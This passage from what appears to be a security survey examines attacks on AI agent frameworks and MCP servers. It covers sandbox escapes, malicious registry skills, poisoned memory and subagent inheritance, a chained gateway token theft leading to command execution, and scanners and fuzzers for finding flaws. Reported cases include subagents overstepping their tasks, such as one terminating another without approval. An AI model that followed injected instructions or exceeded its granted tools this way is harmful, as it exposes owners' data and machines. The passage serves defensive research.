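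Within weeks, researchers found gaps in these checks. GitLab's *GHSA-ww6v-v748-x7g9* (2026) describes how version 2026.2.23 blocked the host's network but let a sandbox join another container's network and reach the services there. An allowlist of networks would have prevented this. An allowlist might not have prevented the flaw in GitLab's *GHSA-m8v2-6wwh-r4gc* (2026), where a path through a symbolic link to a file that did not yet exist got past the checks for both forbidden and permitted folders.

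### Does a container make generated code safe to run?

Many developers of agent applications now offer a containerized version. The argument for running a model's code this way has four premises:

1. The code cannot reach the host.
2. The container holds nothing valuable.
3. The code can send data only to approved destinations.
4. The code cannot change the container's settings.
5. Therefore, the worst it can do is ruin a container that the owner can throw away.

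Code can escape a container through a kernel flaw, though a virtual machine makes this less likely. Code can also leave the container without any flaw. If a coding agent writes a program to a shared folder and the developer later runs it on the host, the agent's code has reached the host through a folder meant for passing files between them. Tracekit Box, which runs agents in microVMs, therefore decides separately whether to return each changed file to the host, but this helps only if it catches the harmful change.

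The second premise is true of a script that sorts public data but not of an assistant that reads invoices. Sandboxes often contain credentials too, as AWS's Code Interpreter does, but this is avoidable. Docker's agent sandboxes (Docker, 2026) and Tracekit Box both have a credential broker outside the virtual machine, and Tracekit Box also removes the key from any reply that contains it. Neither broker protects the invoices, because the agent has to read them.

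Limiting outbound traffic works well for code that needs no network, but much less well for an assistant that can send email. Finer rules help a little. *Sandlock* (2026) presents a sandbox that can distinguish between types of web request, so a tool could be allowed to read from a site but not post to it. However, a request to read a page can still carry some data in its URL.

OpenClaw's container flaw shows how the fourth premise can fail. The remedy is to store the settings where the agent cannot change them. NemoClaw, Nvidia's wrapper for OpenClaw, builds the settings into the container image, and Pirch and colleagues' attack on its configuration failed.

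The argument also depends on the unstated premise that nothing outside the container acts on the code's output. In OpenClaw, the gateway stays on the host and only the tools run in the sandbox. If a sandboxed script prints an instruction, the runtime adds it to the prompt, and the model may respond by calling an email tool, so an attack can get past a container that is working correctly.

NemoClaw avoids this problem by putting the whole agent in the container, but the agent's memory, conversations and accounts are then inside too, which makes the second premise harder to satisfy. The argument therefore works best for a single calculation on data that the owner could publish without harm. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* (2026) rightly describes the feature as "not a perfect security boundary", but one that limits the damage when a model does something foolish.

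### Four agents tested as operating systems

Pirch and colleagues compare an agent to an operating system. The model corresponds to an untrusted user, the runtime to the kernel, tools to system calls, and the model's context to memory. An operating system gives each program separate memory, and its kernel enforces permissions. In the agents they studied, all tool results go into one shared context, and the code that controls file access runs with the same privileges as the code that handles untrusted input.

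The researchers tested OpenClaw, IronClaw, NemoClaw and Nanobot, a minimal agent whose core loop has fewer than 6,000 lines of code. Each was the most-starred agent of its kind on GitHub. Eleven of the 16 attacks began with a message from someone allowed to talk to the agent, and the other five began with a malicious skill. They restored a clean virtual machine before every run and used a kernel monitor to record what the agent did. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries.

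The table shows successful attacks out of those that applied to each agent.

| Target of the attacks | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls and downloaded code | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation of users, skills and memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Host files, settings and secrets | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Messages and web requests | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
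| Logs and audits | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

The three agents with sandboxes stopped most attacks on the host, but their sandboxes did much less to separate one user or skill from another. All four agents revealed one user's secret to a second user and sent messages to people who had never contacted them.

The totals are not a fair ranking of the designs. Both OpenClaw and Nanobot have their sandboxes off by default, but the researchers turned on Nanobot's and ran OpenClaw with its default settings. The test of separation between users is also stricter than OpenClaw's policy, which requires separate gateways for people who distrust each other.

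The choice of model mattered too. The main tests used Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. When Pirch and colleagues repeated them with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, only five of the 16 attacks on OpenClaw succeeded. They conclude that the model has a negligible effect on a substantial part of the attacks, but that conclusion seems too strong for OpenClaw. To save money, they did not adapt their prompts to GPT-5.5, so a more persistent attacker would probably succeed more often.

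IronClaw's results depended less on the model. Six of the seven attacks that succeeded against it also worked with GPT-5.5, and the five it had blocked failed with every model tested. This supports the researchers' main recommendation that the runtime should enforce limits even when the model follows the attacker's instructions.

### Skills with the operator's trust

OpenClaw trusts a loaded skill's instructions, but Suwansathit and colleagues found that it did not check downloaded skills against a signature. They also found no sandbox between a loaded skill and the process that decides which commands may run.

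One skill on OpenClaw's public registry claimed to provide financial data but contained no financial functions. Its instructions required users to first install a helper program, which was malware from the skill's author. The agent would pass this instruction on to its owner, who had reason to trust the agent. OpenClaw's command policy could not stop the attack, because the owner, not the agent, would run the installer. A container around the agent's tools would not have stopped it either.

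OpenClaw's security policy treats installed plug-ins as trusted, a position that GitLab's *GHSA-6c4r-g249-wv3c* (2026) restates. This is defensible for an owner who reads the code before installing it, but much harder to defend for people who pick skills from a public marketplace by name.

Suwansathit and colleagues recommend reviewing skills before publication, signing them, and labeling their text in the prompt as third-party. A signature would show that nobody had altered a skill after its release, but the author of the financial skill could have signed it. The label's effect would depend on the model, as with the note that OpenClaw adds to messages from other sessions. Review is the most promising of the three because a reviewer could have noticed that the financial skill only requested a download.

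Pirch and colleagues propose that each skill declare the permissions it needs, as phone apps do. This would restrict skills that steal files or credentials, but it would not stop the financial skill, which only needed to talk to its owner. Phone users also tend to grant whatever an app requests, and agent owners may do the same.

### What subagents inherit

Some agents divide a large job by creating subagents, which are further agents that each handle part of it. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, assumed that an attacker had already compromised one agent and examined what could then spread to others. They ran OpenClaw in a container, mostly with default settings but with command-line access turned on, and demonstrated four problems:

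- Memory: The researchers told the main agent to read a certain file whenever a user mentioned the word "popcorn". A subagent created to tell jokes about history followed the same rule, although nobody had given it that instruction.
- Tools: A subagent ran a disguised program and set it to start whenever the user logged in. Its original task had nothing to do with running programs.
- Outdated information: The main agent recorded that a shared file was safe while a subagent was changing the file. Neither agent learned what the other had done.
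- Termination: A subagent that reported the price of Bitcoin shut down another that was tracking it, on a user's instruction and without the main agent's approval.

The first and third problems make each other worse. If the main agent has read a malicious instruction, a new subagent can receive a copy of it. Removing the instruction from the main agent later does not remove it from existing subagents.

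All four demonstrations also worked with models from five other companies. Cai and colleagues conclude that the fault lies in the framework, although they do not report how often each attack succeeded. They attribute the termination to the subagent's reasoning, but a model cannot stop another process by reasoning alone. Some tool or gateway function must have carried out the request, and the missing check belongs there.

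Cai and colleagues also examined two other frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, in which a subagent starts from a prepared prompt, does one task and returns the result. These subagents inherit less and cannot be used to shut down others in the same way. They attribute this to the frameworks having fewer features rather than to deliberate security design. For an owner who doesn't need long-lived subagents, leaving them out may still be the simplest protection.

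Their proposed remedy is a capability registry. When an agent creates a subagent, the registry would record the tools and powers that the subagent's role requires, and the framework would check every later action against this record. Nobody could change the record afterwards, and an agent could not grant a power it lacks. The framework would also pass on only the memory suitable for the subagent's role, and subagents would check a shared log of withdrawn information before acting. The paper explains how these measures would block each attack but does not test them. They also require someone to define the roles and label the memory correctly, and the researchers leave the labeling to future work.

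A sandbox also has to cover subagents. In July 2026, OpenClaw disclosed a flaw that could give a session started from inside a sandbox the real location of the workspace folder on the host. The leak was minor because knowing a folder's location doesn't by itself allow the session to open it.

### Protecting an agent's own memory

Isolation is hardest to apply to files that an agent must change to do its job. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) examines how well an operating system can protect an agent's "self-state", the files that hold its memory, instructions and configuration. The paper assumes that an attacker already controls the agent's decisions.

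Suppose the owner asks the agent to remember a preferred currency, and an invoice tricks it into remembering to send copies of all invoices to a stranger. Both notes go into the same file, from the same account, through the same kind of write. Let π(x) stand for everything that a security policy can observe about an operation x. If a is the attack, ℓ is the legitimate update and

π(a) = π(ℓ),

then the policy must allow both or refuse both. The result does not apply to a policy that also reads the content of the note or knows what task the agent is doing.

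The researchers tested five ways to protect a memory file against six methods of changing or removing it. Making the file read-only stopped three of the six. The agent could still restore its write permission, because it owned the file, and it could also delete or replace the file. Giving ownership to the administrator's account stopped one more method, but the agent could still delete or replace the file because it controlled the folder. A separate account therefore protects a file fully only if the agent cannot write to the folder either.

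The other three controls were a setting that makes a file unchangeable and two Linux security features, AppArmor and Landlock. Each stopped all six methods but also blocked an update the operator had approved.

Detection involved a similar trade-off. The researchers compared detectors on 55 attack runs and 60 normal runs, three for each of 20 tasks. In 35 of the attack runs, a model made the harmful change after reading malicious content. In the other 20, the researchers made the change directly from the agent's account. The table shows four of the nine detectors.

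| Detector | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE, which compares files before and after | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco, which applies rules to system activity | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE, which looks for unfamiliar sequences of system calls | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| A decision tree trained on features of file writes | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

AIDE detects file changes whether or not they are malicious, so it raised an alarm in every normal run in which the agent changed its own files, and in no other normal runs. The decision tree raised few false alarms, but it could assess only 23 of the 55 attacks and missed eight of those.

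Backups worked better. Copies stored outside the agent's control restored the files exactly in all eight attacks tested, but an attacker with the agent's permissions could destroy backups owned by the agent's account. As with Ruflo, the owner still has to choose a backup made before the corruption and loses any notes added later.

The researchers used a simplified version of OpenClaw's agent loop on Linux, so the exact rates may not carry over to other agents. The basic difficulty probably applies to any agent that keeps notes, since it needs permission to write them. The researchers suggest treating each update to self-state as a separate decision, for example by sending it through a trusted program that the agent cannot modify. That program could let routine notes through but ask the owner before saving a new standing instruction.

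### What isolation costs

Sandboxing often adds little delay compared with the time a model takes to answer. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that gVisor added about 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection for healthcare agents, while a model's reply took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. Sequential file reads were about 20 to 40 percent slower, but this hardly affected response times because the agents spent most of their time waiting for the model.

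For a coding agent that runs thousands of short commands, *Sandlock* argues that the work of setting up a container or microVM can be out of proportion to a Python script that runs for 50 milliseconds. Its own sandbox uses the host's kernel to restrict ordinary processes and is designed to start in under 10 milliseconds. The trade-off is that the processes share that kernel. Shen and colleagues doubt that a service with millions of users could create a new container for every session. If users share containers to save resources, the service has to find another way to keep their data apart.

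The loss of function is harder to avoid. Nanobot's sandbox works only on Linux, so its developers leave it off to keep the program compatible with Windows and macOS. Shen and colleagues point out that a container suits tasks such as data analysis, which leave the rest of the system unchanged, but not tasks whose purpose is to change a database or a phone. An agent in a container can still connect to a database, but the container then does not protect the records.

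Sandlock can recover part of the lost function for files. It can hold back an agent's changes, show what they would do, and then apply or discard them, so an owner could let an agent reorganize a folder and look at the result before accepting it. This does not work for emails or payments, which the owner has to approve before the agent sends them.

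## How separate flaws combine into a full compromise

An attacker can sometimes take over an agent framework by combining flaws that don't give full control individually, because one flaw supplies what the next one requires. Suwansathit and colleagues reconstructed such a chain in OpenClaw. It begins with a tool call from the model and ends with an outsider running commands on the owner's machine.

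### The OpenClaw gateway chain

Some of OpenClaw's tools connect to the gateway as clients. OpenClaw let a tool call set any address for this connection, so hostile text that misled the model could make the tool connect to an attacker's server instead.

The client's opening message included the gateway's authentication token, so the attacker's server only had to answer the connection to receive it. The attacker could then use the token to connect to the real gateway as an operator.

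Operators can send commands to the owner's nodes through a gateway function called node.invoke. This function could also replace a node's list of approved commands. The attacker could add a program to the list, and the node would then run it.

Suwansathit and colleagues consider each of the underlying assumptions reasonable as long as everyone involved is honest.

| Flaw | Assumption | Principle it broke | Fix |
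|---|---|---|---|
| Address: a tool call could name any server | Whoever chooses the address is trusted | Fail-safe defaults: OpenClaw accepted every address | OpenClaw accepts only loopback on the gateway's own port, or the remote address in the owner's settings |
| Token: the connection carried the token | The server at that address is the owner's gateway | Complete mediation: no code checked whether the server was entitled to the token | The client does not send stored credentials to an address named in a call, so the caller has to supply them |
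| Approvals: a token holder could change the approved commands | Someone who may run commands may also decide which ones to approve | Least privilege: permission to run commands included power over the rules for them | node.invoke refuses to read or change approvals, and callers must use a separate function |

The approvals flaw may not have required an administrator's token. OpenClaw's *fix(gateway): block node.invoke exec approvals* adds a test in which a client with only write permission tries to change the approvals list. The test passes if the gateway refuses the request and the node never receives it.

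To use the token, an attacker on another machine also needs a way to reach the gateway, which listens on loopback by default. Under OpenClaw's documented default, host commands run without approval prompts, so a stolen token might be enough by itself. The approvals flaw matters only if the owner has restricted commands, because it made the chain dangerous to those owners too.

### Whether the whole chain ever worked

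Suwansathit and colleagues derived the chain by comparing OpenClaw's code before and after separate fixes. They do not report running it from start to finish, and the public records of the individual flaws contain no account of anyone else running it or using it in an attack. The evidence for AutoJack is stronger because Microsoft ran that combination of three weaknesses against a working program.

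The closest tested attack on OpenClaw exploits CVE-2026-25253, a flaw that made the control page send the owner's token to an address taken from a link. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw/Clawdbot has 1-Click RCE via Authentication Token Exfiltration From gatewayUrl* (2026) describes similar next steps, in which the attacker uses the token to change the sandbox and tool settings and then runs code. But that attack starts in the owner's browser, not with a tool call.

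The paper's references make its chain hard to check. It cites two advisories, but the public record for one describes CVE-2026-25253. The other, GitLab Advisory Database's *OpenClaw Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Node Invoke Approval Bypass* (2026), concerns a different flaw in node.invoke that let a client forge the fields marking a command as approved. Tenable's *CVE-2026-28466* (2026) lists four code changes that fixed the forgery, but not the fix for the approvals flaw.

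The address flaw has its own advisory, GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw Gateway tool allowed unrestricted gatewayUrl override* (2026), which describes a much smaller problem and doesn't mention stolen tokens. A caller could make the OpenClaw host try to connect to other machines and perhaps learn which ones were reachable.

The order of the fixes may explain this. The fix for the token flaw, Mier's *Security*, has a much lower number on GitHub than other contributions listed beside the approvals fix. GitHub assigns these numbers in order, so OpenClaw probably stopped sending stored tokens to such addresses before it fixed the other two flaws. If so, the full chain was possible only in versions before Mier's change, which Suwansathit and colleagues omit.

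They also call the chain unauthenticated, whereas the advisory for the address flaw stresses that the attacker must be able to call certain tools. It adds that only authenticated operators and trusted automation can do this in a typical installation. But the model can call tools too, and OpenClaw doesn't treat the model as trusted. An outsider without an account could therefore have started the chain if the agent read and followed the outsider's instructions.

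### Severity scores for chained flaws

The address flaw has a CVSS 3.1 score of 7.6. Its advisory rates the effect on confidentiality as high and the effects on integrity and availability as low. Raising those two ratings to high, as for an attacker who can run commands, and leaving the rest unchanged gives a score of 8.8. CVE-2026-25253 also scores 8.8, and its advisory treats the token theft, the changed settings and the code execution as one flaw. How much of an attack chain a score reflects therefore depends partly on how many steps the advisory includes.

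CVSS is designed to rate individual vulnerabilities. The *CVSS v3.1 User Guide* (2019), published by FIRST, which maintains the system, also includes guidance on scoring chains of vulnerabilities. An analyst can give a chain its own score by combining the difficulty of exploiting the first flaw with the damage done by the last. This step is optional, and Suwansathit and colleagues did not take it.

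A flaw's severity score can also depend on other defenses working. According to Mondoo's *GHSA-ccg8-46r6-9qgj*, OpenClaw rated a different approval bypass as medium because it treats authenticated gateway callers as trusted operators. This makes sense while only operators have tokens, since they gain little by skipping an approval prompt. The same bypass is far more serious once another flaw has given a stranger the token.

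The forged approval fields flaw in OpenClaw was critical on its own, with a severity score of 9.9, although it also required a valid gateway credential. Suwansathit and colleagues cite this flaw but describe the advisories behind their chain as moderate or high in severity.

Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026) describes another OpenClaw chain in which one flaw was already critical. Cyera, a data security company, found four flaws that an attacker with code running inside the sandbox could use:

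- Two exposed files outside the sandbox and secrets in environment variables. They score 7.7 and 8.8.
- One let a local program with a valid token claim to be the owner, because OpenClaw trusted a flag that the program itself had set. It scores 7.8.
- One let the attacker write files outside the sandbox, for example to leave a back door. It scores 9.6.

Cyera notes that an attacker could use three of the four flaws in parallel, so fixing one would leave others usable. Each step in the gateway chain depends on the one before, so any of the three fixes breaks the chain.

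Scores also vary with the version of CVSS. The Hacker News' *Four OpenClaw Flaws Enable Data Theft, Privilege Escalation, and Persistence* (2026) gives two scores for each of the two file flaws Cyera reported. The flaw that allows writing scores 9.6 under one version and 6.3 under the other, while the flaw that allows only reading scores 7.7 and 6.3, so the second version rates them the same. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* warns that CVSS does not measure risk. An owner deciding what to patch first also has to consider which flaws are open at the same time.

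### Scattered checks or one policy boundary

Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the gateway chain to OpenClaw's separate trust checks. Each component applies its own, and none checks the whole path from the model's tool call to the command on the node. They argue that fixing one component at a time leaves such chains possible.

The proposed alternative is a single policy boundary. Every request would carry a label showing whether it came from the agent, an operator or another session. One component would decide whether that source may use the requested command with the given arguments.

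Other OpenClaw flaws support their diagnosis. GitLab Advisory Database's *OpenClaw authorization bypass* (2026) concerns the function that approves pending commands. OpenClaw correctly required a special permission from clients that called this function directly. But a client without that permission could send an approval command in a chat message, and OpenClaw would then call the function through an internal client with more privileges.

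Two more flaws in OpenClaw could send gateway credentials to the wrong address. In April 2026, OSV described one in the procedure for connecting to a remote gateway. If the owner declined to trust an address, OpenClaw still filled it in at the next prompt, and accepting it there sent the credentials to that address. In July, GitLab described another feature that could send the credentials to a loopback address chosen by the model. Counting the control page and the gateway tools, at least four parts of the program had a similar flaw.

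However, a boundary that only examined requests to the gateway would not have prevented the token theft, because the token left in an outgoing connection to the attacker's server. When the attacker then used the token, the request would have carried an operator's label. The boundary could still have blocked changes to approvals through node.invoke, but to stop the theft, the policy would also have to cover outgoing connections.

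A central check is also a single point of failure, as OpenClaw's guard on its saved configuration showed. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) traces the failure to a list of forbidden settings that developers maintained by hand. The list fell behind as they added settings to the program, so a manipulated model could change settings for running commands, routing network traffic and forwarding credentials, and the changes survived a restart.

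But scattered checks don't back each other up. They guard different routes, so the attacker needs only one faulty check. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 20 routes each have their own check and that each check has an independent 2% chance of being faulty. The chance that at least one route is open is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

A central check with the same 2% chance of a fault would fail much less often, although a failure could open every route. Developers can make such a failure less likely with fail-safe defaults, as OpenClaw did when it gave the guard a list of permitted settings instead. They can also limit the damage by putting an independent barrier behind the check, such as a restricted operating-system account, so that an attacker has to get past both.

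### Which flaws come first, in the middle and last

In *ASTELD*, Li and colleagues sort OpenClaw's flaws into six classes: authentication failures, approval bypasses, command-handling errors specific to one operating system, prompt injection, malicious skills and unsafe configuration. They then describe four chains of flaws.

| Chain | First link | Middle link | Last link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser takeover | The owner opens a hostile web page | The attacker obtains the gateway token | The attacker runs shell commands |
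| Malicious skill | The owner installs the skill | The skill alters the agent's memory or instruction files | A later trigger leads the agent to leak credentials or run commands |
| Hostile document | The agent reads a web page, email or document | The agent gets around an approval check | The agent sends private data to the attacker |
| Spread between agents | Several agents read the same hostile message | The agents save it to memory | The agents repeat unauthorized actions |

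Three of the four chains begin with hostile content, two with prompt injection and one with a malicious skill. Only the browser takeover begins with an authentication failure. The gateway chain and Cyera's chain can also start with prompt injection. Malicious skills were easy to publish because OpenClaw's marketplace required only a GitHub account at least a week old. Li and colleagues report that Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 in its first audit of the marketplace.

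The middle links give the attacker more authority or make the attack last. In the gateway chain and the browser takeover, the attacker gains authority through a stolen token. The malicious skill and the message that spreads between agents instead persist through the agent's memory, which OpenClaw reloads after a restart. Some middle links are interchangeable. For example, Li and colleagues list CVE-2026-22172, a flaw that let a client give itself administrator permissions. Fixing the approvals flaw would not have stopped an attacker who could use CVE-2026-22172.

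The last step in a chain is often an intended function of the agent, such as running a command or sending a message, rather than a flaw. None of the four chains involves unsafe configuration or errors specific to one operating system, although an exposed gateway would make a stolen token much easier to use.

Four chains are too few to establish how often each class occurs in real attacks, and Li and colleagues assembled them from other reports without testing them. They attribute the brute-force guessing in their browser takeover chain to CVE-2026-25253, but guessing does not appear in the advisory for that flaw. The chain that spreads between agents is the most speculative, because it works only if agents save untrusted messages to memory, and Li and colleagues know of only one empirical study of it.

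The attack chain that starts with a hostile document may not need a middle step. Li and colleagues point out that the agent can run a shell command directly instead of bypassing an approval check.

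## Finding and repairing the flaws

Any one of three fixes would have broken OpenClaw's gateway chain, but someone had to find the flaws first. In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues counted 16,433 JavaScript and TypeScript files in OpenClaw, too many to check by reading alone, so developers use programs to search for flaws. Static analysis examines source code without running it, while dynamic testing runs the software on hostile inputs to see what it does.

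Two measures describe how well such a program works:

recall = real flaws reported ÷ all real flaws

precision = real flaws reported ÷ all reports

A tool that flagged every line of code would have perfect recall, but its reports would be useless. Recall is also hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of a program's flaws, so researchers usually measure it against known ones.

### Scanning OpenClaw's source code

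Zhang and colleagues wrote ClawAudit, a set of static-analysis rules for agent runtimes, organized by their five STRIDE-based categories. They started with OpenClaw's 602 advisories and removed 130 whose fixes they could not trace and 26 with no code to scan. For each of the remaining 446, they downloaded the version of the affected files from just before the fix changed them.

They wrote the rules using the 229 advisories published before April 1, 2026, and tested them on the 217 published later. They finished the rules before collecting the later advisories and ran the test only once, so they could not have adjusted the rules to suit it.

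ClawAudit adds 47 rules to Semgrep, which looks for patterns in the structure of code, and 30 to CodeQL, which turns code into a database that people can query. One CodeQL rule reports code that builds a file path from a variable with a name like "filename" if the surrounding function never checks that the path stays inside the permitted folder.

| Scanner | Recall with general rules | Recall with ClawAudit added |
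|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 47 of 217 (21.7%) | 145 of 217 (66.8%) |
| CodeQL | 30 of 217 (13.8%) | 163 of 217 (75.1%) |

The general rules did badly because they were written mainly for web applications. ClawAudit helped most with flaws that look similar each time. Across both sets of advisories, it caught 13 of the 15 flaws involving symbolic links, and Semgrep's general rules caught none. ClawAudit helped least with incomplete lists of forbidden items, the mistake behind the failure of OpenClaw's configuration guard. Even with the new rules, CodeQL caught only eight of 16 such flaws. A list with a missing entry looks like any other list, so a scanner would need a record of what the list should contain.

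The recall figures are probably too high. Zhang and colleagues counted an advisory as detected if the scanner reported anything in a file the fix had changed, even if it reported a different problem on a different line. A rule set that raises many false alarms scores well on this measure. Without a comparison group of files with no known flaw, we can't tell how many detections happened by chance.

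ClawAudit raises many false alarms. On OpenClaw's June code, Semgrep produced 3,473 reports and CodeQL 3,756. A reviewer checked 25 from each and found three real matches in each group, a precision of 12%. The reviewer counted a match as real if the code fit the pattern the rule described, even if an attacker couldn't exploit it. If the 12% rate held throughout, CodeQL's reports would include about 450 real matches and 3,300 false alarms, though a sample of fifty is too small for a precise estimate.

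All six real matches came from narrow rules, including one for a sandbox that is off by default and one for an authentication function that allows access by default. The rules that produced the most reports had no real matches in the sample. A maintainer with limited time could therefore run only the narrow rules and accept lower recall.

### Why the rules may not transfer

Zhang and colleagues expect many of the rules to work on other agents, because those agents have similar components. They did not test this. Their later advisories came from the same project as the earlier ones, so the test shows that the rules work on new OpenClaw flaws.

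The rules depend heavily on names. They flag a variable as possibly attacker-controlled based on its name, and they identify a safety check by its function name, such as isPrivateIp. In a project with different naming habits, the scanner would raise false alarms where it failed to recognize a check and miss flaws where a variable's name didn't suggest attacker control. The rules also cover only JavaScript and TypeScript, so a framework written in Python would need new ones.

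Some rules were too specific even for OpenClaw. With ClawAudit, CodeQL caught 18 of the 20 command-injection flaws in the earlier advisories but only six of the ten in the later ones. Two of the rules were too narrow to cover the pattern of the later flaws.

Other projects could copy the method and write rules from their own advisories, but few have hundreds to work from. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) found only 24 confirmed MCP vulnerabilities in public CVE records as of February 2026. Those records are also incomplete. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found 35 MCP server vulnerabilities in CVE records, and a total of 53 after searching projects' advisories and issue trackers.

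### Attacking the running software

Two studies from late 2026 found flaws by running the software. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) tested MCP servers, and *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents. Each testing program has the same name as its paper.

| | ToFu | AgentLens |
|---|---|---|
| Software tested | 273 MCP servers | Five coding agents |
| What each test consists of | A single tool call | A conversation of up to five turns |
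| What the language model does | Helps choose the checks and suggests starting inputs | Looks for weaknesses and writes the tests |
| Suspected flaws | 508 | 70 possible attack paths |
| Confirmed flaws | 253, in 118 servers | 44, with at least six in every agent |

ToFu uses fuzzing, which means running a program on many unusual inputs. Most fuzzers look for crashes, but a tool that opens a forbidden file may appear to work normally. ToFu therefore checks each tool's behavior against the description that tells the model what the tool is for. If the description says that a path must be inside the workspace, for example, the tool should not open a file anywhere else. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 matches tools to a collection of 74 prepared checks, and ordinary code decides whether a tool has failed one. ToFu tested each tool for 60 seconds and did much longer runs on 34 servers.

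Ananto and colleagues reviewed the 508 suspected flaws by hand. They rejected 103 as harmless and removed 152 duplicates, which left 253 distinct flaws. Counting the duplicates, about 80% of the reports were real, compared with 12% for ClawAudit, although the two reviews used different standards. Running a tool gives evidence that a scanner lacks, such as which file the tool opened.

More than two thirds of the 253 flaws involve text that a tool returns or logs without neutralizing special characters. These flaws do harm mainly when another program mishandles the text, such as a browser that runs it as a script. Another 64 are path traversal flaws, which are more directly dangerous, and three are command injection flaws. During the tests, one tool deleted files outside its workspace and another closed terminal sessions it did not own, so Ananto and colleagues advise running such tests in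 a sandbox.

The 43% rate of such flaws applies only to the servers tested, not to all MCP servers. The researchers started from 13,875 records and chose servers in two programming languages with at least ten stars on GitHub. They then excluded most of these because the servers would not run properly, often for lack of an account or another service. The excluded servers may be better or worse than those tested.

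ToFu also doesn't test who can call a tool. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested this on 414 MCP servers on the public internet in July 2026. It reports 68 vulnerabilities and found that 91.8% of the tested servers did not use OAuth. Some of those may require a static key instead, so the share open to everyone may be lower. More worryingly, the wider group of 640 servers offered 687 tools that could run shell commands without access controls. A stranger could use such a tool to run commands even if it had no flaw in how it handles input.

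### Following an attack through a whole agent

AgentLens is designed to find flaws that become dangerous only after several steps. It maps an agent's components and how they call one another, then marks suspected weaknesses and existing defenses on the map. The suspected weaknesses come from public reports about similar components and from a scan of the source code by Claude Code. AgentLens then traces paths from the places where outside text enters to sensitive operations, such as running a command or changing a file. For each path, a model writes a test and a realistic conversation to deliver it. Lv and colleagues confirmed the results by hand. AgentLens took about 40 minutes per agent on average, not counting that review.

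One confirmed flaw was in Aider, a coding agent that can fetch web pages. Aider asked the user to approve a web address before fetching it but did not check whether the address belonged to an internal service. A user who trusted a project's documentation could therefore approve a request to a cloud server's private metadata service.

Twelve of the 44 confirmed flaws have received CVE numbers so far, and six of those depend on the model obeying hostile text. In two of the six, a malicious coding standard leads the agent to write unsafe database code. OpenClaw would probably close such reports as prompt injection that bypasses no policy or sandbox. The other six are closer to ordinary framework flaws, including two cases of path traversal and an OAuth response sent without encryption. Lv and colleagues have not disclosed details of the remaining 32, so we can't tell how many of the 44 flaws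 a change to the framework's code could fix.

To measure recall, Lv and colleagues collected 20 known vulnerabilities in an OpenClaw version from March 2026. AgentLens found 15 of them (75%) and raised no false alarms. ClawAudit's recall was 75.1%, but the two programs aren't necessarily equally good, because AgentLens was tested on a shorter list that included only flaws the researchers could reproduce.

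Neither ToFu nor AgentLens can show that a program has no flaws. ToFu reported between 427 and 436 suspected flaws in each of three identical runs, but only 342 appeared in all three. Repeating a test therefore finds suspected flaws that a single run misses.

### What the language model contributes

Lv and colleagues also asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to find the 20 OpenClaw flaws without AgentLens. It found none on the first attempt and two on each of the next two attempts. With AgentLens, the same model found 15, so the map and the tests accounted for most of the detections. Changing the model mattered less. On Aider, AgentLens confirmed eight flaws with Opus 4.6 and seven with GLM-5.2.

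Ananto and colleagues compared ToFu with a code review by Claude Sonnet 5, which reported problems in 119 of the 273 servers. ToFu had confirmed flaws in 71 of these. Nobody checked the reports for the other 48, and at least some could be right. For example, Sonnet 5 reported problems in seven tools in a server for the content-management system Sitecore, but ToFu could not test those tools properly because it had no account to log in with.

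These results show that models released in 2026 can find flaws in real frameworks and servers, especially as part of a structured search. Anthropic has since released stronger models than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5, so the scores for models working alone are probably lower than what is possible now. Attackers can use the same methods on open-source frameworks, so it is more important to repair flaws quickly.

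### How developers respond to reports

In Shen and colleagues' sample of 221 vulnerabilities, developers acted on 133 (60.2%) within 60 days and on another 26 after that. The other 62 (28.1%) had no mitigation. Developers ignored or disputed the reports of 52 of these, and acknowledged the other ten without acting on them.

The median time to a mitigation was 11 days for the 159 vulnerabilities that developers tried to mitigate. Including the 62 still open, it took somewhere between 11 and 50 days for half of the sample to have a mitigation.

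Only 73% of the attempted mitigations were effective. Mitigation failed for 43 of the 221 vulnerabilities, and nobody tried to mitigate another 62, so 105 (47.5%) remain exploitable.

Nearly all the failures had one of two causes. Some developers relied only on a security notice or an experimental package. A notice protects users who read it, understand it and change how they use the program, but attackers can still exploit everyone else's installation.

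Other developers filtered the input but left gaps, as LangChain's developers did with PALChain. Filtering can work well when valid inputs have a simple form, as account numbers do, but there are many ways to write the same action in program code.

Flaws in which a tool receives unfiltered model output were the hardest to repair. They account for 52 of the 221 vulnerabilities but 24 of the 43 failed mitigations. By this count, mitigation failed for 46% of these flaws and for 11% of the others.

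Better filters may not help much here, because such a tool often exists to run whatever the model writes. Shen and colleagues suggest dividing general tools into narrower ones. A data-analysis agent, for example, could have separate tools for fetching data, processing it and drawing charts instead of one tool that runs any code. The charting tool would not need network access, and its developer could define valid requests much more precisely. The drawback is that the agent can no longer do things its developer did not plan for.

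### Whether coding agents can write the repairs

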